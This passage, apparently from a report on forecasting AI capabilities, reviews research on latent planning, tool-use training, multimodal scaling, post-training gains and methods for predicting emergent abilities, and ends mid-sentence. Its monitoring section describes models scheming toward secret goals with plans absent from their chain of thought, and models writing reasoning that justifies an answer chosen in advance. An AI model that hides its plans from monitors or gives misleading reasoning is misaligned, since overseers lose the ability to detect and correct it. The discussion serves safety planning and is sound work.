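Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for latent planning in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first used probes to predict a token eight positions ahead. In ordinary text the probes did no better than word frequencies, but they did much better in couplets, where the rhyme came about eight tokens after the newline. The advantage of probing at the newline rather than at the second line's first word grew with scale. In Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the other two families it was clearly above zero only in larger models.

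They then replaced activations to test whether the models used this information. For example, when the first line ended in "fright", they inserted the activations from a version ending in "fear" and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear" instead. The table shows the largest models and one smaller Gemma model.

| Model | Switched after a change at the last word | Switched after a change at the newline |
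|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

High numbers at the last word are weak evidence of planning, because turning the model's representation of "fright" into "fear" is much like changing the prompt. A model that chose its rhyme only at the end of its line would switch too. Success at the newline is stronger evidence, because it means the model has carried the rhyme forward to that position before starting the line. Only Gemma-3-27B did this. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads. They used only five pairs of prompts, but no other model exceeded 7% at the newline, so the result is unlikely to be chance. They didn't test whether the model wrote the rest of the line to lead up to the rhyme, so this is evidence of forward planning only.

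Planning at the newline doesn't depend on size alone, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lacks it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) could also change the rhyme at the newline in a 9-billion-parameter model from the older Gemma 2 family, although Ma and Rui could not in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma-3.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models and conclude that planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters, the smallest size they tried. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over many first lines ending in each rhyme, then added the difference between the two averages at a single token to steer the model from one rhyme to the other. After the model wrote a second line, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the unsteered model supply the missing word. It produced the intended rhyme more often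 than chance, so the rest of the line had been leading up to that rhyme. Steering at the end of a question also changed how often all 23 models wrote "a" or "an" before their answer.

These results conflict less with Hanna and Ameisen's than they seem to. Maar and colleagues tested whether a plan has any effect on the words before its target, and found some effect in small models, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model plans well enough to choose the right word unaided. Their couplet test may also have hidden weak backward planning, because the model could look up the rhyme in the first line, which stayed in the prompt. Both groups found that planning gets stronger with model size. Together, the results suggest that traces of planning appear at around 1 billion parameters, and that models use it reliably only at larger sizes, which vary with the task and the model family.

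### Early signs in a smaller model

The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model is an example of how planning can appear early. It had planning features when it succeeded, often lacked them when it failed, and performed much better when researchers amplified them. On an ordinary test, it would have received only a middling score. If amplifying a feature turns failures into successes, the rest of the mechanism is already in place, and a larger model may only need to activate the feature more reliably.

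A plan that probes can read is a much weaker sign of planning if changing it doesn't affect the output. In the largest Llama model, probes found rhyme information at the newline, but changing it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. A safety team could run probes first because they take little compute, then replace activations wherever the probes succeed. Neither step requires transcoders, which Ma and Rui say take compute comparable to a second training run. It is unclear whether such signs are good enough to forecast when an ability will arrive, and the Qwen-3 results cover only one model family and a few simple tasks.

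### Unspoken plans and monitoring

Many developers monitor their models by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. A latent plan does not appear there. Hanna and Ameisen worry in particular about scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal, because researchers have so far caught models scheming by reading their chains of thought. As models become able to plan more without writing the plan down, a chain of thought that shows no scheming becomes weaker evidence that the model is not scheming.

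Maar and colleagues point to a milder case that already occurs. When a prompt nudges a model towards a wrong answer, the model often writes reasoning that justifies it. The model must have represented the answer before writing the reasoning that leads up to it, so this looks like forward and backward planning over a much longer text than a couplet.

However, nobody has used these methods to show hidden planning over many steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that activations early in a chain of thought sometimes contain a rough idea of the final answer, but precise signals appear only near the end. Answers based on the early signal were worse than those the model gave directly, without any written reasoning, so the signal is unlikely to come from a worked-out plan. Choosing a noun in advance is much simpler than scheming, and Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning of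 any kind in Qwen-3.

### From 14 billion parameters to the frontier

The 14-billion figure doesn't directly apply to other tasks, since Hanna and Ameisen found separate circuits for articles and rhymes. They think models learn to plan piecemeal, wherever planning lowers the loss enough to justify the capacity it uses. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in fifty is "a" or "an", and that a fifth of these are "an". A model that predicted articles using only those proportions would have an average loss of 0.5 on each one, so perfect planning would lower its average loss over all tokens by 0.01. Couplets are so rare in most training text that planning their rhymes would lower the loss far less. A larger model has capacity to spare for such small gains, so it may plan in many situations where a 14-billion-parameter model doesn't.

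Frontier models may also plan more because developers train them with reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" from the training text before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake has little effect on later predictions. In reinforcement learning, the model continues from its own words, and a bad start can spoil the rest. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this puts more pressure on models to plan, but they didn't test it. The evidence on post-training in general is mixed. Maar and colleagues found stronger planning in models trained to follow instructions than in the pretrained versions, but in Qwen-3 this training improved planning for verbs and slightly worsened it for articles.

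Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* provides the most direct evidence from a frontier model. It describes a way to translate activations into ordinary sentences. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the translations indicated that it was planning to end on "rabbit". A readable plan isn't enough to establish latent planning by Hanna and Ameisen's standard. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Anthropic's researchers also edited some of these translations and saw the model's output change, but the translations can contain false claims and vary with the layer examined.

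For now, safety planners should assume that a frontier model can plan at least a line of text ahead without writing the plan down, since the much lighter Claude 3.5 Haiku could. The model's developer has to measure how much further ahead it plans, because outsiders can't access a closed model's activations.

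## Tool use and multimodal integration: what came with scale and what was trained in

Tool use means calling outside programs, such as a search engine, code interpreter or browser, to complete a task. Models can do this mostly because developers trained them to, so a developer can choose when to start teaching a model to operate a browser and have safeguards ready by then. Latent planning, by contrast, seems to develop during pretraining without anyone aiming for it, much as GPT-3 became able to add three-digit numbers at a size nobody had chosen for that purpose.

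Few abilities come from scale or training alone, because the same training can do nothing for a small model and help a larger one a great deal. To separate the two effects, researchers have to compare models of different sizes given the same training, then models of the same size given different training.

### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a language model make most of its own training data for tool use. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. The method had four steps:

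1. Given a few handwritten examples, the model picks places in ordinary web text where a tool might help and writes a call for each.
2. A program runs every call and records the result.
3. The researchers keep a call only if it makes the next few tokens easier to predict.
4. They insert the remaining calls into the text and fine-tune the model on it.

In the third step, they keep a call if

L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

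L⁺ is the loss on the tokens just after the call when the model sees both the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the loss without the call and the loss with the call but no result. The researchers choose the threshold τ for each tool. In a sentence about the length of the Nile, asking the question-answering system for the figure cut the loss by 2.08, making the tokens that followed about eight times as probable on average.

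On three sets of arithmetic word problems, the fine-tuned model scored 40%, 29% and 44%. With its tools blocked, it scored 15%, 6% and 15%. GPT-3, which is about 25 times as large, scored 14%, 10% and 20%.

Schick and colleagues then repeated the training with three of the tools on four smaller models from the GPT-2 family. Tools began to help at about 775 million parameters. The models with 124 million and 355 million parameters did about as well without them, except on questions where they could use the Wikipedia search engine, perhaps because it is easy to use. Since all these models were trained to use tools, the result doesn't show at what size models would start using them without that training. It also applies only to very simple tool use, since Toolformer made at most one call per question and couldn't refine a search that returned nothing useful.

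Even the trained model could appear unable to use tools. Under ordinary settings, it called a tool for only 8.5% of the questions in one set of web questions and scored 19%, about the same as with no tools. When the researchers let it start a call whenever the token for doing so was among the ten most likely next tokens, it used a tool every time and scored 26%.

### Reinforcement learning with tools

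Developers first got models to use tools by prompting them to alternate between reasoning and tool calls, then by fine-tuning them on recorded examples. According to *ToolRM* (2025), models trained this way often did poorly on complex or unfamiliar tasks, and researchers began using reinforcement learning with automatically checked outcomes. OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to train o1, its first reasoning model, to write long chains of thought. In 2025 and 2026, developers added tools to this kind of training and turned reasoning models into agents, which work on a task over many steps and act on what they find.

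In a typical round, the model receives a task, such as finding the faulty function in a large body of code. It writes some reasoning and then a tool call. A program runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues until it gives an answer, which a checker scores. The model makes several attempts at each task. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the training update depends on how each attempt compares with the others:

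advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

where r stands for the scores. Training makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task. With pass-or-fail scoring, a success rate of p and G independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

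With eight attempts per task, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time can learn from 0.8% of its tasks, while one that succeeds 5% of the time can learn from 34%. The second model scores only slightly higher on a benchmark but can learn from about forty times as many tasks. Scale can therefore determine when reinforcement learning starts to work, even though the developer decides when to apply it. Developers can make it work sooner by starting with easier tasks or worked demonstrations.

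Tasks can also be too easy. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that every attempt at a large share of tasks got the same score, and that this share grew with model size. It probably grew because larger models solved more of the tasks on every attempt. If so, developers need harder tasks as their models grow.

Model size also affects how a model uses its tools. *One Tool Is Enough* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to use a single tool for navigating code. Successful calls became more frequent during training. The 7-billion-parameter model started with a lower success rate and ended up making many more calls, while the larger models found their targets with fewer.

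Some developers now train for tool use during pretraining. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) notes that open model families such as Qwen include dedicated agentic pretraining. Planners therefore can't assume that models will learn to use tools only after pretraining.

Frontier models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* notes that this change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests that these may have contributed to the faster improvement, but developers changed other things in the same period.

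### Size and training compared

In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) varied both model size and training. They had a language model write 64 artificial apps, such as shops and messaging services, with databases and tasks for an agent to complete. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models on successful attempts at these tasks by a stronger model, GLM-5.2. They trained 849 models at four sizes, with different amounts and mixtures of data. The table shows success rates before and after the largest training run.

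| Test | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, harder tasks | 14.7% → 66.4% | 26.4% → 77.0% | 61.5% → 81.5% |
| ASTRA-Bench, personal assistance | 57.4% → 74.2% | 71.8% → 76.8% | 80.2% → 82.3% |
| BFCL, multi-turn tool calls | 27.3% → 51.1% | 39.3% → 53.6% | 54.4% → 65.0% |
| New artificial apps | 0.3% → 53.0% | 1.5% → 64.0% | 20.0% → 69.8% |

Before training, the models score near zero on new artificial apps at 4 and 9 billion parameters and 20% at 27 billion, which looks like a typical emergent ability. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model solves more than half of these tasks. A planner who saw only the earlier scores would have wrongly concluded that a model of that size was too small for them.

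Size still matters, since on ASTRA-Bench and BFCL the 4-billion-parameter model scores lower with extra training than the 27-billion-parameter model does without it. Szot and colleagues left 2-billion-parameter models out of this comparison because those models had done far worse in earlier tests. But the scores before the extra training don't isolate the effect of scale, because the Qwen developers had already trained these models for tool use.

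For each model size, the researchers fitted a rule that predicts the score from the training data:

predicted score = σ(c₀ + c₁ × log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b₁ × log₂ T)^ν

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and c₀, c₁, b₀, b₁ and ν are fitted constants. A is the number of apps, S the number of different databases for each task, D the amount of data in each database, and T the number of tasks per app. The first factor sets a ceiling that depends on the variety and complexity of the data. The second describes how close the model gets to that ceiling as T increases. The researchers fitted the rule without the quarter of runs that used the most computation, then used it to predict those runs' scores. Some of those runs used 16 times as much computation as any in the fit. The average error was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for a rule that only counted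 tasks.

A developer can therefore forecast quite well what more training of this kind will do for a model of a given size. But training for an ability doesn't guarantee it. Szot and colleagues also fine-tuned models on an older dataset of about 335,000 examples of simpler tool use, and the models got worse in five of eight comparisons. Their own gains also depended on having a stronger model to imitate. A frontier developer may not have one, and would then have to rely more on reinforcement learning.

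### How images become tokens

Multimodal integration means using text, images, sound or video together in one model so that each can inform the others. A language model processes a sequence of vectors, one per token, so a developer must turn an image into such a sequence. Developers usually cut the image into small squares and run them through an encoder, a network that produces a vector for each square. A small connecting network then converts these vectors into the form the language model takes as input. With squares 14 pixels wide, an image of 980 by 980 pixels becomes 4,900 tokens.

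A model that also produces images needs a way to turn its output back into pixels. *More Than Seeing* (2026) contrasts two designs. Chameleon represents images as discrete tokens, which it can predict one after another as it does with words. Transfusion uses next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images, starting from random noise and gradually removing it until an image remains.

Developers also choose when to combine the modalities. The most common approach, according to *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), is late fusion, in which developers join a finished language model to a separately trained image encoder. This lets them add vision to an existing model whenever they choose. In native multimodal training, a single model learns from text and images from the start, so vision develops during pretraining.

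### When modalities compete and when they help each other

Aghajanyan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, compared models trained on two modalities with separate models that had seen the same number of tokens of each. They call it competition when the combined model does worse, and synergy when it does better. Their scaling law has the form

combined loss = average of the two separate losses − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

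where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. C is the benefit of learning the two modalities together, and the last two terms are the cost of sharing one model. C stays fixed while the cost shrinks with scale, so at some point the two are equal. The researchers call this point the competition barrier. As an invented example, suppose that C is 0.05 and that the cost is 0.2 for a 1-billion-parameter model and halves with each tenfold increase in size. The model would reach the barrier at 100 billion parameters.

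If such a barrier exists, the benefit of combining modalities would come with scale, and developers could forecast it. But they would be forecasting loss, and *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) reports that lower loss on images didn't lead to better scores on vision benchmarks.

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage to late fusion over early fusion. Early-fusion models, which have no separate image encoder, performed better at small sizes and were more efficient to train. Performance improved further when different parts of the network could specialize in different modalities.

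*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that several earlier studies couldn't isolate the effect of pairing images with text. They lowered the share of paired examples by adding plain text, which also increased the total amount of data.

### BAGEL

*Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tracked several multimodal abilities through one long training run. The model, BAGEL, can interpret, generate and edit images. It has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on about 5 trillion tokens. The table shows how many tokens it had been trained on when it reached 85% of its best score on each kind of test.

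| Ability | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Understanding images | 0.18 trillion |
| Generating images from text | 0.68 trillion |
| Ordinary editing | 2.64 trillion |
| Editing that requires reasoning | 3.61 trillion |

In the later stages of training, the multimodal model BAGEL improved at image edits that require reasoning, such as surrounding a statue with the national flower of the country that invented sushi. Before about 3.5 trillion tokens, it tended to return the original picture almost unchanged. Its score on such edits then rose from 15 to 45 out of 100. Deng and colleagues call this emergence, and it was not clearly visible in the loss curves.

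The order is plausible, since editing draws on both understanding and generation, but the evidence that scale alone brought the last ability is weak. At around 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, the researchers doubled the image resolution and raised the share of sequences that mix text with several images or video frames from 25% to 45%. These sequences resemble the editing tasks more than captioned images do. The higher resolution barely affected ordinary editing, so the new data mixture is the more likely cause, if either is. A second run with the original mixture would have helped separate the mixture's effect from that of longer training.

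The early figure for understanding also partly reflects prior training, because BAGEL started from an already trained language model and image encoder. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) avoided this problem by training models from scratch. It reports that world modelling, such as predicting how a scene will change, emerged from general training on text and images, and that vision needed far more data than language.

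Deng and colleagues measured BAGEL's progress with its written reasoning switched off. In a separate test of the finished model, letting it reason in writing before drawing raised its world-knowledge score from 0.52 to 0.70. Some checkpoints may therefore have been capable of more than the progress curves show.

### Abilities that arrive after pretraining

A base model can hold an ability that a cheap later step brings out, sometimes long after pretraining. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much such steps add. They asked how much more training computation a model would have needed to improve by the same amount without the step:

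compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the computation used to train the original model, and C′ is what an unenhanced model would need to match the enhanced one. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 on some tasks, although GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much computation. Toolformer's gain on those tasks, C′/C, was therefore more than 20, and its fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computation as the original training.

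| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Added training cost | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| WebGPT, which gave GPT-3 a web browser | over 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
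| LATS, a program that runs a model as an agent | over 10 on coding | none | about 80 times |

Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in pretraining compute would, while fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. Individual figures are rough because they come from other researchers' experiments, which may have used benchmarks that favoured the technique. A gain on one task may not carry over to another. Toolformer, for example, gained nothing on translation. The gains probably don't multiply when developers combine techniques. The measure also can't be applied to tasks that no model can do without tools, since no amount of extra pretraining would be equivalent.

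Reasoning training is the most important later case. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated what it added to models such as GPT-4o, probably the basis for o1. On difficult science questions, the gain was equivalent to using about nine times as much pretraining compute. Across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, centered on about 10. Reasoning training probably increased training compute by less than 20%. In Claude models, about half of the gain came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. These estimates rest on guesses about which base model each reasoning model was built from, and about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

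The date when a model was pretrained can therefore be a poor guide to when it gains an ability. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and OpenAI taught it to use a web browser in 2021. The size of the pretraining run can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A planner needs a calendar of both pretraining and post-training runs, with tests after each. The calendar also needs to include tests of old techniques on larger models, because Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gain more from them.

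A developer can schedule only its own training, but others may also improve its models. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, which few organizations could afford. Fine-tuning at 0.1% of that would cost about $50,000, within reach of many groups that have a model's weights, and anyone with ordinary access can try new prompts or agent programs. Davidson and colleagues therefore treat a measured level of dangerous ability as a lower bound and suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level considered dangerous. Compute-equivalent gains give a rough idea of how wide the buffer should be. If later improvements can help as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a model that is one such increase short of a dangerous ability could acquire it without another large training run.

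## Predicting an ability from smaller models

A developer about to start a larger training run usually has smaller models trained in much the same way, and can test them for the abilities it worries about. If the smaller models already show a little of an ability, the developer can extrapolate to the larger one. If they show none, it has to look for traces that ordinary scoring misses. Researchers have developed five main methods, which differ in what they require and how far ahead they can predict.

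### From computation to loss to task score

Many researchers forecast a model's loss first, because loss follows a steady trend, and then work out what that loss implies for a task:

1. Train several small models with the methods and data planned for the large one.
2. Fit a curve of loss against training computation and read off the large model's loss.
3. Test many saved checkpoints on the task and fit a second curve, of score against loss.
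4. Put the forecast loss into the second curve.

For the second curve, Gadre and colleagues used a form that other researchers have since tested widely:

score = m × e^(g × L) + n

where L is the loss and m, g and n are fitted constants. Models trained on the same data tend to score alike when their losses are equal, whatever their size, so one training run can supply many points for this curve.

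The best-known forecast of a frontier model's ability went straight from computation to task score. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company first predicted GPT-4's loss on its internal code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It then predicted how often GPT-4 would pass HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of the computation. For the second forecast it fitted

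−(average of ln(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

where C is the training computation and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI registered forecasts for six groups of problems before training finished, having sorted the problems by how hard smaller models found them. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the other groups did almost as well, except the easiest, where GPT-4 fell short of the forecast.

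OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation is impressive, but it left out the 15 hardest problems because the formula requires a pass rate from every small model, and the rates on those problems were too low to estimate. A new dangerous ability is likely to resemble those problems. The formula also predicts the average logarithm of the pass rate, which differs from the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but converting the average logarithm back gives 30%.

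OpenAI also described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which models performed worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline. The company said it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

Other researchers have found that forecasts are useful over a shorter range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) repeatedly forecast the pass rate of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, each time leaving out more of the larger checkpoints. The forecasts were useful as long as some of the remaining checkpoints had been trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With only smaller checkpoints, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

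### Measuring very rare successes

An ordinary test with one attempt per item can't tell a success rate of 0.001% from zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured such rates by brute force, with a method they call PassUntil. It needs a series of small models and a program that can check answers:

1. For each test item, sample answers from a model until r of them pass, where r is 1 or 2, or until a cap such as 100,000 attempts.
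2. Estimate the success rate as r / K, where K is the number of attempts.
3. Plot ln(−ln(success rate)) against ln(number of parameters) for the series.
4. If the points lie on a straight line, extend it to the size of the planned model.

The straight line follows from the power law for loss. If the loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power of the model size N, and at the same speed for every token, then the probability of the whole answer is

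success rate = e^(−c × N^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice gives ln c − α × ln N, which is a straight line in ln N.

With r = 1, the estimate in step 2 tends to be too high. For an item that a model truly solves 0.1% of the time, r / K averages about 0.7%, because an occasional early success makes r / K very large. A tester can remove this bias by waiting for at least two successes and using (r − 1) / (K − 1) instead.

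Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on code plus general text. They used the models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the performance of one with 2.4 billion. They tried two methods, fitting one line to the average success rate and fitting each test item separately. For items that small models almost never solved, the separate fits also used the loss on a correct answer.

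| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Working out dates | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract highlights the first row, where the item-by-item forecast was off by 0.05%, but the same method was off by 19% on films. These are still good forecasts for tasks that the model fails at least 94% of the time. However, the target model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for the forecast. Because training data grew with model size, training the target model took about 2.6 times as much computation.

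The method also failed in ways that matter for safety. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an odd pattern from examples in the prompt. On three of them, the smallest models had no successes in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success grew faster than the formula allows, so a developer who extended the straight line would have expected the ability later than it appeared. The researchers call this accelerated emergence, and they fitted curves to it only afterwards.

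Multi-step reasoning can't explain why the curve bends toward faster improvement. If every step follows the formula, the hardest step increasingly limits overall performance, so improvement slows. A model may instead contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a faster-improving one taking over at some size. The bent curves fit this idea, but nobody has found the mechanisms. If this is right, measurements of the slower mechanism are little help in predicting when the faster one will take over.

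PassUntil also doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, since guessing produces far more correct answers than a small model's slight ability does.

### Fine-tuning small models to bring the ability forward

Some abilities leave no usable trace in a small model's answers until someone trains the model on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that such training moves the point at which performance starts to rise towards weaker models, and that more training data moves it further. They turned this into a forecast:

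1. Take checkpoints from a small model's pretraining run, all of which perform at chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data, find the pretraining loss at which the score begins to rise.
4. Fit how this point moves with the amount of data, and extrapolate down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

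They describe the score and the moving threshold with two formulas:

score = A × max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k × (ln D)^α + C

L is the pretraining loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E(D) is the loss below which the ability appears, B is the score at chance, and the other letters are fitted constants. The researchers fit both formulas together, along with a range of plausible thresholds.

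They tested the method on OpenLLaMA, an open model family, by making forecasts from the 3-billion-parameter model and checking them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On four standard benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They also left out later checkpoints to measure how early they could have made a successful forecast. On MMLU, the first model with the ability took 4.3 times as much computation as the best model needed for the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 for grade-school mathematics, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

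Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a harder task, the APPS programming benchmark. Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters solved 0.04% of its problems, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16%. The team predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but couldn't check this because no Llama 2 model of that size existed. In this forecast, a difference of 0.15 in loss corresponded to nearly five times as many parameters. An error of 0.1 in loss, which they count as a success, could therefore mean being wrong about the size by a factor of almost three.

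The method predicts when an ability will first appear but gives little information about how fast it will improve afterwards. It may also fail for agents, which have to combine many skills that a narrow set of examples doesn't teach. It also requires training data for the ability, so a developer that wants to forecast whether a model could help with weapons would have to assemble the kind of material it is trying to keep out of its models.

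If misusers could get the model's weights, the intermediate results may be more useful than the final extrapolation. Misusers could then fine-tune the model, so the threshold that matters is the one after fine-tuning, which the developer can measure directly.

### Combining many public models into a few factors

A developer with only three or four small models has few points for a curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other organizations had already trained. Public models differ in how efficiently their developers turned computation into ability, so plotting them all against computation gives a blurred picture. Ruan and colleagues plotted them against a few measured factors instead:

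1. Collect scores for many models on standard benchmarks. They used eight benchmarks and 77 models from 21 families.
2. Use principal component analysis, a way of finding the weighted sums that capture most of the variation, to reduce the scores to a few factors.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the factors to success on the target task, using only weaker models.
4. Use the curve to predict stronger models.

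In symbols,

error on the target task = h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

where S₁ to S₃ are the factors, σ is an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, and the rest are fitted constants. One factor, roughly general capability, explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores. Adding a factor for reasoning and one for programming brought this to about 97%.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. Using models that were barely above chance, it predicted performance on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as unscrambling words. With many models close together in ability, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. They published their fitted curves in May 2024, before the next models came out, and four months later the curves also predicted the performance of 20 new models well, including Llama 3.1 with 405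 billion parameters.

The method also closely predicted GPT-4's performance on two collections of agent tasks, using data from models weaker than GPT-3.5. HumanEval scores were among the most informative inputs. A smaller study is often enough, since predictions from 12 well-chosen models were about as accurate as those from all 47 in a test on grade-school mathematics.

All these forecasts used the stronger model's own scores on some benchmarks to predict its results on others. To use the method before a training run, a developer has to forecast the factors first. This is possible because the main factor rises linearly with the logarithm of computation within a model family, but the extra forecast adds another source of error.

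A new kind of training could also change how the factors relate to a task. The check on new models ended on 1 September 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so it does not show whether curves fitted to older models hold for models that reason at length.

### Watching for an internal precursor

The methods described so far compare models of different sizes and can't predict when an ability will appear within a particular run. Baherwani and colleagues found that this timing varies with the random seed. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tried to predict it by watching for a part of the mechanism behind the ability that forms early. The paper is a single-author preprint on small models trained on one consumer graphics card.

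The ability he studied is induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, as in the counting task that Baherwani and colleagues used. Of the two attention heads it needs, the one that attends to the previous token has to form first, and Howe used that head as the precursor. The procedure is:

1. Choose an internal structure that has to form before the ability does.
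2. Train many small models, recording at short intervals how far the structure and the ability have developed.
3. Train other models in which the ability can't form, to count false alarms.
4. Fit the delay between structure and ability, fix the rule, and test it on new runs.

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and runs in which the precursor formed earlier almost always gained the ability earlier (rank correlation 0.977). The precursor gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it detected the ability as it appeared. Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the true time in all 15 runs he had set aside.

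To count false alarms, he trained ten models on the same artificial language without repeated sequences, so they had no reason to learn induction. None triggered the alarm. He then designed a second language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. In this language, the precursor appeared in all ten models that couldn't learn induction, and the rule raised a false alarm every time. When he also required early signs of the ability in the model's output, the false alarms disappeared in both languages.

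The fixed delay of 975 steps didn't hold up either. Halving the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of data per training step) more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, a proportion worked better:

step at which the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step at which the alarm fires

with a range of 1.11 to 1.36. An alarm at step 5,000 would therefore predict the ability at around step 5,950, or between 5,550 and 6,800. The rule passed a test on five runs with a learning rate Howe hadn't tried before.

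Even if the same proportion held at the frontier, warning of an ability that appeared on day 60 of a run would come only on about day 51. That would leave enough time to pause the run, but not to build a safeguard that takes three months. Howe also points out that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that frontier developers do only one run per model, with no comparison runs in which the ability is blocked.

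### From small-model scores to a forecast

A developer could combine heavy sampling with extrapolation, as in this invented example. The developer tests four small models, each trained with ten times as much computation as the one before, on tasks that a program can check. It wants to forecast how a fifth model, trained with ten times as much computation as the fourth, will do on the same tasks.

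| Computation (smallest model = 1) | Success rate | −ln(success rate) | ln(−ln(success rate)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005% | 9.90 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6.91 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5.12 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 3.51 | 1.25 |

The smallest model succeeds once in 20,000 attempts, so the developer needs about a million attempts to see 50 successes. The last column falls by about a third in each row, which is close to a straight line. With x as the base-10 logarithm of computation, the line that fits best is

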